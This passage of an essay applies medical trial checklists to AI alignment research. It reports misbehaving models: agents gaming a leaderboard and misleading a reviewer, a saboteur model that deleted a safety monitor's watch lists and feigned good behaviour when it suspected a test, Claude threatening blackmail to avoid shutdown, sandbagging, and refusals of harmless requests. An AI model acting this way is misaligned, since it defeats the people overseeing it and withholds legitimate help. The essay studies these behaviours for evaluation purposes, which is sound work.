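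In METR's first trial, screen recordings showed that developers used AI on 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden, at least once by accident. Recordings are better evidence than developers' own admissions, though they can't show what someone does on another device.

Secret use of AI makes the two groups more alike. Suppose AI raises the success rate of anyone who uses it by 10 percentage points. If 90% of the AI group use it and so do 20% of the controls, the difference between the groups will be only 7 points:

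10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to and gives the 7 points. Dividing by 0.7 gives the effect of using AI, as long as the assignment affects success only through that use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the intention-to-treat estimate as the main result and an estimate like the second as a check.

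For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. Some suggested an amnesty at the end of a trial, when participants could admit without penalty that they had broken the rules and researchers could then exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but excluding people is risky. Those who cheated may have been struggling most, and removing them would make the control group look more capable than it was. Researchers could instead use the confessions to estimate how many people in the control group used AI, and adjust the result as above.

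### What to do when participants can't be blinded

The practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that blinding participants is often infeasible, because people almost always notice that they are talking to an AI. The results therefore reflect both what the model can do and what participants expect of it. Blinding the assessors and analysts helps, but it can't separate these two influences.

Researchers who want to know what will happen when novices get access to chatbots should count the novices' confidence in the chatbot as part of the effect, but should treat it as a source of bias if they want to know how useful the model's advice is.

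The 2026 guidelines ask researchers to report separately whether participants, staff, assessors and analysts were blinded, and to say plainly when blinding was impossible. If people grade the work, researchers should remove identifying details, shuffle the order, use graders who have no other role in the study, and measure how often the graders agree. This advice is sound and close to what Lang and Stroup want from drug trials, although the guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

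Another recommendation is to give the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. Like a sham procedure, this holds everything else constant, so the effect of a better screen layout isn't mistaken for a benefit of AI. It doesn't blind participants, however, because they will notice that they have no AI.

Researchers can blind participants if they compare two models instead of including a no-AI group. Both groups would get a chatbot, and neither would know which one. Participants would also have little reason to withhold tasks or cheat. The trial would no longer measure the total effect of AI, but it could test an alignment method.

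The researcher with the method for reducing flattery, for example, could ask 200 volunteers to discuss a business plan that contains a serious flaw. Half would talk to her new model and half to the original. Afterwards, each volunteer would decide how much of a fixed sum to invest in the plan. If people who used the new model invested less, her method would have changed what users do as well as how the model sounds. She should include some good plans too, because a model that discouraged investment in every plan would also pass this test.

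Such a trial would be far quicker than the biology one, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. But one of the biology trial's co-authors, writing for METR, points out that trials like this measure a model's ability together with people's ability to use it, and this trial would share that limitation. If the volunteers ignored what the chatbot told them, the method for removing flattery would appear to have no effect, even if it had worked completely.

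## Appraising an alignment paper with medicine's checklists

Most readers know a trial only from its published report, and medicine has two kinds of checklist to help them. CONSORT lists what researchers should report about a randomised trial. Cochrane's RoB 2 is for judging how likely one of the trial's results is to be biased. If researchers report that the recruiting doctor kept the assignment list in his desk drawer, they satisfy CONSORT's item on allocation concealment, but a reader using RoB 2 should rate the result as being at higher risk of bias.

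### Does CONSORT improve reporting?

Trial reports have often left out basic information. In a sample of 616 trials from December 2006, 75% didn't report how the researchers concealed allocation, as Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) note in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*.

A group of trialists, statisticians and journal editors published the first CONSORT statement in 1996. The latest revision, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram showing how many participants entered and left each group. Researchers should state who generated the random sequence, how they hid it, whether the staff who enrolled patients could see it, whom they blinded and how. They should also declare any outcome or analysis they hadn't planned. New items cover data sharing, how staff actually delivered the treatment, and what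 other care patients received. Hopewell and her colleagues say CONSORT is not meant to measure a trial's quality.

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1% level. Trials in the endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the differences may arise because journals that endorse CONSORT have more careful editors. Three of the review's five authors led CONSORT's development.

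Hopewell, Boutron and their co-authors ran a randomised trial of a website that produced a checklist tailored to each study. Researchers revising a paper for one of 46 journals got either the full website or a dummy version that only drew the flow diagram. The researchers, editors and assessors didn't know which version was used. Papers revised with the full website reported 51% of the important items, compared with 47% for the dummy version, a difference of 4 percentage points (confidence interval −2 to 10).

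That rules out the 15-point gain the trial was designed to detect. But the trial tested a checklist that arrived late, at journals that endorsed CONSORT without enforcing it. The journals also had trouble recognising randomised trials, and over a third of the papers were excluded from the analysis, mostly because they reported another kind of study.

### From signalling questions to a rating

RoB 2 replaced Cochrane's original bias tool in 2019. Reviewers apply it to one result at a time, because the same trial can count deaths reliably and measure pain badly. It has five domains, each with several "signalling questions", of which these are typical, in paraphrase:

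| Domain | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Did the assignment stay hidden until the patient had joined? |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Did anyone change a patient's care because they knew the treatment? |
| Missing outcome data | Could missing results depend on how those patients fared? |
| Measurement of the outcome | Could knowing the treatment have influenced the assessor? |
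| Selection of the reported result | Did the researchers pick this result from several after seeing the data? |

Reviewers answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm then suggests a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for each domain.

In the eczema trial, a reviewer would ask whether the doctor who assessed the skin knew what each patient had taken. If he didn't, and his method was otherwise sound, the risk of bias is low. If he did, the reviewer asks whether knowing could have influenced his assessment. It couldn't if the outcome were death, so the risk would still be low. With eczema it could, so the reviewer asks whether it probably did. If it probably didn't, the rating is "some concerns", and if it probably did, the rating is "high risk".

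The result is at low risk of bias overall only if it is at low risk in all five domains. A high rating in any domain makes the overall rating high, and ratings of "some concerns" in several domains can do the same, according to *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*. Reviewers don't add up points, because a trial could then make up for an unconcealed allocation list with a well-matched placebo. Turner, Boutron and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of assessing bias in Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions*, trace this practice partly to a 1999 study of the hazards of quality scores.

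Reviewers on the same team tend to agree with each other. In *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes*, two reviewers gave the same RoB 2 rating 83% of the time. They would have agreed about 37% of the time by chance, so their kappa was (83 − 37)/(100 − 37), or 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two reviewers in the sports study had a kappa of 0.91.

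Colleagues who have discussed how to use a tool will probably agree more than strangers would. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, outsiders re-rated 109 trials of physical therapy without seeing Cochrane's ratings, and the overall kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.02. They used the original tool. Cochrane designed RoB 2 partly to make ratings more reliable, so teams may agree more now. But some teams mix up the two versions. *Effects of movement behaviors on preschoolers’ cognition*, for example, reports using RoB 2 but rates trials as "unclear", a category from the original tool. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* cites a study of 208 reviews, 34% of which did not make clear whether the reviewers had followed the guidance.

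Turner, Boutron and their co-authors also cite evidence that reviewers rate trials differently when they don't know who wrote them. A RoB 2 rating is one team's opinion, and it is useful mainly because readers can see the team's reasons.

### An experiment with 1,601 training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do alignment research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the three authors work. The agents tackled ten alignment failures, including flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

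Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results on a shared forum and leaderboard.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that the method had closed:

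(trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A method that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the shares, so a method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap scores 43%. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero.

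This rule discourages methods that work on only one benchmark. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is reading), the team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

They added several other safeguards, most of which have a rough equivalent in medicine:

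| Safeguard | Nearest medical equivalent |
|---|---|
| A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns only scores | Independent outcome assessor |
| The agents never see one benchmark, which sits under a user account they can't read | Locked assignment list |
| Each agent describes its method in a "mini-paper", frozen before any results | Registered protocol |
| A monitor reads the code before training and rejects methods that break the rules | Panel that checks eligibility |
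| Another monitor searches the agents' records for cheating afterwards | Monitors who visit trial sites |

The rules forbade agents to use benchmark data or to train the small model on text written by a stronger one. The monitoring system also rejected code that didn't match its mini-paper, and any later edit needed new approval.

The search for cheating flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent had copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

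The true rate of cheating could be higher than the 2.4% that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so the agents were in effect judged by a copy of themselves. Anthropic says it is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents tend to reveal it in their reasoning. Researchers could check by planting known examples of cheating in some records and counting how many the monitor flags.

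### Rating two of the paper's results

Chen and colleagues report that their agents' best methods made models safer than leaving them untrained, and that the agents beat human researchers. The two results need separate ratings. For the untrained comparison, the best evidence comes from Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores what happens. RoB 2 was made for trials on people, so these ratings stretch it, and another reader could reasonably disagree with them:

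| Domain | Best methods against untrained models, on Petri | Agents against human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Low | High |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Low | High |
| Missing outcome data | Low | Low |
| Measurement of the outcome | Some concerns | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | Low | High |
| Overall | Some concerns | High |

**Randomisation process.** The trained and untrained models start as identical copies, so the risk of bias is low. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve. That is reasonable, just as an eczema trial needs people with eczema, but it means the results apply to models with an obvious problem.

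The comparison between the agents and the humans involved nothing like random assignment. The 28 human researchers came from a pool of vetted experts and picked the failure they felt most confident about. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

**Deviations from intended interventions.** The human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't test it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. Chen and colleagues then implemented the human ideas, some of which left settings to be tuned. An idea that damaged the model's general abilities scored zero, and the human researchers had no chance to find the problem and fix it. On three of the seven failures that humans worked on, no human idea scored above zero.

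An experienced researcher would normally run the method, see that something had broken and try again. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison and treat it as a sign that agents can supply promising methods for humans to refine, which is a fair reading.

In another, fairer experiment, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both kinds of run did about equally well, which suggests that the repeated testing mattered more than the starting idea. The experiment doesn't show how well a human would do with the same chance to test and revise.

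The untrained models had no sham training, so the comparison can't show which part of a method worked. But training alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because a model trained with a method from the bottom of the leaderboard scored worse on deception than the untrained model (8.1 versus 7.5 on Petri, where higher is worse).

**Missing outcome data.** Excluding 39 methods for cheating is less worrying than excluding 39 patients, because the methods are candidate treatments, not people receiving one. None of the excluded methods would have been the reported one anyway. Reviewers could reject a human's proposal before anyone tested it and give that person's place to someone else, which would tend to favour the humans.

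**Measurement of the outcome.** The same evaluator and benchmarks scored the agents' methods and the humans', so measurement poses no obvious problem for that comparison. The Petri scores are more open to bias, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them, and it may favour answers in its own style. The rule against training on a stronger model's writing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

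The model that runs a Petri conversation also invents a new scenario each time, so the trained and untrained models don't get the same questions. These differences should average out over enough conversations.

**Selection of the reported result.** The agents' score on each failure is the best of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. The best of six human ideas would look about 4 points better. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differ in quality and a high score is some evidence of a good method. Chen and colleagues disclose the problem. Retraining each winner several times with new seeds and reporting the average would remove the part of the bias due to lucky training runs.

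It is odd that Chen and colleagues count rerunning a method in search of a lucky score as cheating but report the highest of 150 scores. Unlike the agents who reran their methods, they didn't mean to exploit chance, but chance inflates the highest score regardless of intent.

Anthropic's public summary makes the humans look much worse than they were. On deception, it shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the agents' figure is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the humans' figure is an average of six researchers' proposals, good and bad. The summary also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human method between 60% and 70%.

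### What the hidden benchmark can still prove

Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on each leaderboard, chose the one that did best on the hidden benchmark, and tested it on Petri and on larger models. Because the hidden benchmark was used to choose this method, the method's score on it is biased upward. They acknowledge this, and the bias is probably small, since picking the luckiest of three equally good methods raises the expected score by less than one standard deviation.

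They also report a result without this bias. The top method on each leaderboard, chosen without looking at the hidden benchmark, beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The tests on larger models reused the hidden benchmark, so their results may keep a little of the bias. Petri deserves the most weight because it was not used to choose the methods.

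The leaderboard looks less impressive on Petri, where most of the improvement over the untrained model had come by the middle of the ranking. On deception, a method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, against 7.5 for the untrained model (lower is better). On prompt injection, the scores were 2.5, 2.1 and 8.7. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that such small models can't get much safer. Luck may also explain part of the winners' lead on the leaderboard.

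In another experiment, Petri was not an independent measure because the agent was trying to improve the Petri score. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Testing the result with a different tool would show how much of the improvement was specific to Petri.

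### Side effects and careful wording

An alignment method can have side effects, such as making the model worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues checked for this by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They disqualified a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on at least one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

With 200 to 300 questions per test, this check can miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop on all ten probably isn't. Chen and colleagues report this and say the check only rules out a collapse.

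In the RECORD trial of rosiglitazone, the company had to show that the drug was not much worse than the older ones, and too few patients would have made that harder. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, by contrast, a smaller test makes it easier for a harmful method to pass. They could instead set the largest drop they would accept, say 5 points, and require the confidence interval for the difference to exclude any larger drop.

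A model can also look safer by refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues added a check for this when the agents worked on a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. Of the 73 submissions they rejected, 69 failed it. The highest-scoring submission, at 48, failed this check, and the best submission that passed every check scored 22.

The wording of the claims varies with where they appear. Anthropic's summary says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which the paper's own figures contradict. The paper's wording improves on the earlier version on the company's research blog, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The blog version says in one place that the methods preserve general capability, while the paper says "largely preserves".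 The blog version also describes the judge of success as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The paper refers only to benchmarks chosen in advance, which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and an LLM grades some of them.

Readers know about most of these weaknesses only because Chen and colleagues disclosed them. A paper that reported only the winning scores would offer less to criticise but wouldn't be more trustworthy. RoB 2 sensibly lets reviewers answer "no information" when a paper omits details, and that answer often prevents a low-risk rating.

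### Questions to keep, rewrite and add

RoB 2's questions about assessors and selective reporting need little change for an alignment paper. The ones about enrolment and care need rewriting, and some problems that matter for AI models have no question at all:

| Status | Question for an alignment paper |
|---|---|
| Keep | Did the graders know which model wrote each answer, and could that have influenced them? |
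| Keep | Did the researchers choose this result from several after seeing the data? |
| Rewrite | Did a script assign the seeds and tasks after the researchers had fixed the list? |
| Rewrite | Did each method get the same computing time, tuning and number of attempts? |
| Rewrite | Did the researchers account for every run, including crashes and disqualified methods? |
| Add | Could the test questions, or close copies, have reached the training data? |
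| Add | How many methods did the researchers score on this test before choosing one? |
| Add | Could the model tell that it was being tested? |

Leakage of test data is the most important addition. Chen and colleagues used file permissions to hide their final benchmarks from the agents, but many of those benchmarks are public, so Claude may already have been trained on them. An agent could then unintentionally write training examples that resemble the hidden test.

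The small models may have seen the benchmarks too, but this is less of a problem because it would usually raise the untrained model's score as well. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden test was another part of a benchmark already used to score the agents, so success there is weaker evidence that a method works more widely.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the agents knew. The main text says their instructions never mentioned the hidden benchmark, but an appendix says the instructions mentioned that it existed without revealing it. This probably made little difference to the results, but a reporting checklist should prompt researchers to settle such details before publication.

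Chen and colleagues checked for awareness of testing in their experiments on larger models. A judge rated each model's signs of suspecting a test from 1 to 10, and the researchers rejected any method that raised the rating significantly. This check detects suspicion only if the model voices it.

### Checklists written for AI

The existing AI checklists cover related kinds of study. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains, CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to CONSORT for clinical trials of treatments that use AI, including which version of the algorithm the researchers used and how people worked with it. The companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, does the same for trial protocols. Both assume a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same throughout the trial, but an AI company may update its model halfway through.

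STREAM (2025) sets out criteria for reporting tests of AI models, beginning with tests for chemical and biological dangers. The criteria cover six areas and are intended to make the tests easier to repeat and compare. STREAM does not cover randomised trials of AI assistance, for which the 2026 guidelines make 33 recommendations.

| Checklist | Kind of study | How it would help with Chen and colleagues' paper |
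|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | Clinical trials of AI treatments | Recording exact model versions |
| STREAM | Tests of AI models, at first for chemical and biological dangers | Describing the benchmarks and Petri |
| 2026 guidelines | Randomised trials of AI assistance | Planning a fairer comparison with human researchers |

None of these checklists was designed for a paper that tries many training methods and reports the best. Such a paper could borrow CONSORT's flow diagram, counting methods instead of patients at each stage. Chen and colleagues give most of the numbers for one of their side experiments on jailbreaks. Three teams of agents proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. Of these, 405 passed the checks for lost capability and excessive refusals, and each team had one winner. The winners did well on the benchmark their team was scored on, but on held-out benchmarks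 they scored, on average, about the same as the untrained model.

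## Where alignment lacks settled outcomes: blind auditing games

Researchers testing a heart drug can count deaths, but alignment researchers have no outcome as settled. If a model behaves well in 10,000 conversations, it may be aligned, or it may have a flaw that those conversations didn't reveal.

Developers can't wait for a model's flaw to do damage. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that they have to prepare for the most severe harms before seeing any.

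*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that flaws that arise by themselves are hard to study because researchers often don't know the true answer. Auditing games get around this by planting a flaw in a model on purpose and testing whether other people can find it. The flawed model is called a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. The organisers know which flaw was planted, so they can hide it from the auditors and then check the auditors' answers.

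### Finding a flaw that someone planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues describe a game in which one team trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this objective secret. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, but the fourth, which didn't have the training data, failed to.

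With only four teams, nobody can tell whether the fourth failed for lack of data, lack of skill or bad luck. In another game that year, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The auditors could not identify these models just by talking to them, which fits the idea that access matters.

More games would settle the question, but people can't play the same one twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says it is also nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Anthropic replaced the people with AI agents, which it can restart from the same point any number of times. A single agent found the hidden objective in Marks's game 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate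 rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so both figures may be too high.

An auditing game needs some harmless models, because an auditor could otherwise do very well by accusing every model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared two harmless versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. An automated agent tested all five in about 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman then had two hours to read the results and say which models were saboteurs, the same job he does before Anthropic releases a model.

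Bowman classified all five models correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do that one time in 32, so the score alone is moderate evidence. The transcripts are better evidence, because he found clear acts of sabotage in them by all three saboteurs. Engineers had asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and it stopped the crashes by deleting the monitor's lists of what to look for.

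The automated agent flagged only one of the three by itself. It had recorded damning examples from the other two, but these didn't stand out in the averages because even the harmless versions misbehaved more often than the models Anthropic sells. Treutlein and his co-authors acknowledge that they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and they limit their claim to saboteurs that act openly.

### Fifty-six models with a secret

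*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations in which a model behaved that way, and others on thousands of invented documents about a model that did. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes four models for each behaviour.

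An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each investigation with ten guesses. An LLM judge counted it as a success if any of the ten was right. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that set up conversations and had the model write the user's lines | 53.2% |
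| A helper that wrote the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model while steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often reported flaws they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. The agent also neglected good tools. One tool let it have the model continue a passage, but when the agent had to write the passage itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of its investigations.

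How Sheshadri and his co-authors trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22.2% with the hardest. The best tool found 86.6% of the planted behaviours in the easiest kind, so researchers who had built only easy models would have thought the problem nearly solved. In the hardest kind, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

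Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the agent is not blinded to this. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model. Allowing the agent ten guesses is also generous, because in a real audit nobody can say which of the ten is right.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The best tools in AuditBench may have worked partly by detecting traces of the training that produced the flaw. One model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. When the auditing agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations, and this led the agent to the flaw. A flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training might leave no such trace, and Sheshadri and his co-authors accept that their models may be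 easier to audit for this reason.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a flaw affects the chance of finding it. They made 61 small models using seven training techniques and tried to find the flaws with interpretability tools. Success depended heavily on the training technique, even after they allowed for how strongly each model showed its flaw. When they mixed the flaw into a model's ordinary later training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, it was often harder to find.

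Planting a flaw can also damage the model's other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model trained to follow a secret rule for buying cars and to answer only "yes" or "no". It could no longer explain its decisions, so an auditor who asked for its reasons learned nothing.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in a model that answers medical questions, and had an agent audit 163 versions. An interpretability tool revealed more of the racial bias in versions that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in versions that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage to a model's abilities can make a flaw easier or harder to find, so researchers cannot simply subtract its effect.

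A failed audit is therefore probably more informative than a successful one. Auditors who miss a crude flaw that was deliberately trained into a model have little reason to trust themselves to find a subtle one, while auditors who find the crude flaw may still miss subtler ones. The inference from a failed audit is also uncertain, because AuditBench trained its models not to confess, and a natural flaw might be less well hidden.

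### An exact score for the wrong thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Even a perfectly blinded test that is scored without error can lack construct validity.

Refusals are a good example because they are easy to count. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two LLM judges graded the same answers from a Gemini model. They agreed 97.9% of the time on whether the model had refused. They agreed much less on whether it had given unsafe help, and replacing one judge with the other raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. A researcher who wants a reliable outcome would choose refusals, the outcome used in that study.

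The refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on questions about biological research and scored how well they told dangerous requests from harmless ones. The score, Youden's J, is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of both scores zero, while one that refuses 60% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones scores 0.55. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model and scored close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and scored higher.

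Hiding the models' names from the graders would have changed none of this, because a blinded grader counts refusals just as accurately. Relying on a proxy measure was also the mistake behind CAST, where the drugs did suppress extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

When a measure is disputed, comparisons between groups can be more reliable than absolute rates. Changing judges in the Gemini study nearly tripled the unsafe rate but reduced the measured effect only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. As with human assessors, much of a judge's strictness cancels out in the comparison.

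Tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users or developers, are harder to defend. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 paper in which the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many such tests rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses or control conditions. In one well-known test, Claude Opus 4 read emails revealing that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said the researchers had closed off the model's other options one by one until blackmail was the best one left. He added that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

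The threats are easy to count, but it is unclear whether they measure a tendency to scheme or only what a model will do when it has few other options. A good control would keep the emails revealing the affair but remove the planned shutdown. If the model made just as many threats, self-preservation couldn't be the reason.

Several researchers told Transformer that the criticism applies to some studies and not others, and the institute's paper makes the same point. The criticism also applies outside research on scheming. Harry Mayne of Oxford and his colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations of all kinds and found that the papers often didn't define what they were measuring.

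### Models that recognise a test

People in a drug trial know that researchers are watching them, and they may behave better because of it. This does little harm to the comparison if the treatment and control groups are equally aware of being watched, but two AI models may differ in that awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three companies beat that company's older ones.

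This shows what models can recognise when asked, but they mention being tested much less often unprompted. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. These rates exclude cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model because it mentioned being tested too often for the results to mean much.

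Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is less clear. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening their internal sense of being tested, but the size and direction of the change vary by model. Another team added or removed remarks about being tested in open models' written reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers.

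An employee demanded that one of Treutlein's saboteurs release another AI model without permission. The saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that this might be a test and that refusing might win it more autonomy for real sabotage later, then refused. An auditor who saw only the reply would have marked it as good behaviour.

Suppose that a coding model hides its mistakes in 40% of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 10% when it suspects a test. The original model suspects a test in 20% of the test tasks, so its measured rate is 34%. A new training method does nothing except make the model better at spotting tests, and it now suspects 60% of them. The measured rate falls to 22%:

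0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%

In this example, which uses invented figures, the method seems to have removed a third of the problem, but real users, whose tasks don't look like tests, still get hidden mistakes 40% of the time. This resembles functional unblinding, except that the subject has detected the experiment rather than its group assignment.

The example is plausible. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, covert misbehaviour fell but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from that awareness.

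Researchers should at least measure how often each model recognises the test and report it beside the main result. They can also build tests from real conversations and, if they have access to the model's internals, try to suppress the recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently during tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model.

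### Three training runs and 3,000 answers

In a trial with 3,000 patients, each patient responds to the drug more or less independently, but 3,000 answers from three training runs provide far fewer independent results. If one run happens to produce a model that flatters a lot, all 1,000 of its answers come from that model.

Suppose a researcher trains three models with a method that has no effect and three without it, then tests each on 1,000 prompts. On average, 40% of the models' answers are flattering, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. The two groups' averages differ by 4 points.

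If she treats all the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. A gap of 4 points would then arise by chance less than once in 500 experiments, so she would report a real difference. But the runs also vary, and allowing for this raises the standard error to about 4.3 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Her 3,000 answers per group carry as much information as about 260 independent ones, and she has only three runs from which to estimate how much runs vary.

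More prompts would hardly help, since even 10,000 for each model would leave the standard error at about 4.1 points. She would do better to train ten models in each group and give each only 100 prompts, which would lower it to about 3.1 points with a third as many answers. Training costs more than asking questions, which is probably why researchers are tempted to use more prompts on fewer models. Medical researchers face the same choice when they randomise whole hospitals, and they have to count hospitals as well as patients.

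Other results are clustered too. Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that wrote the transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations looked, so 50 conversations with one model are not 50 separate samples of real use. AuditBench ran 896 investigations with each set of tools, but they covered only 14 behaviours, planted in copies of a single model. That is enough to compare tools on those behaviours, but they are a small sample of the ways a model could go wrong.

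### Results that go out of date

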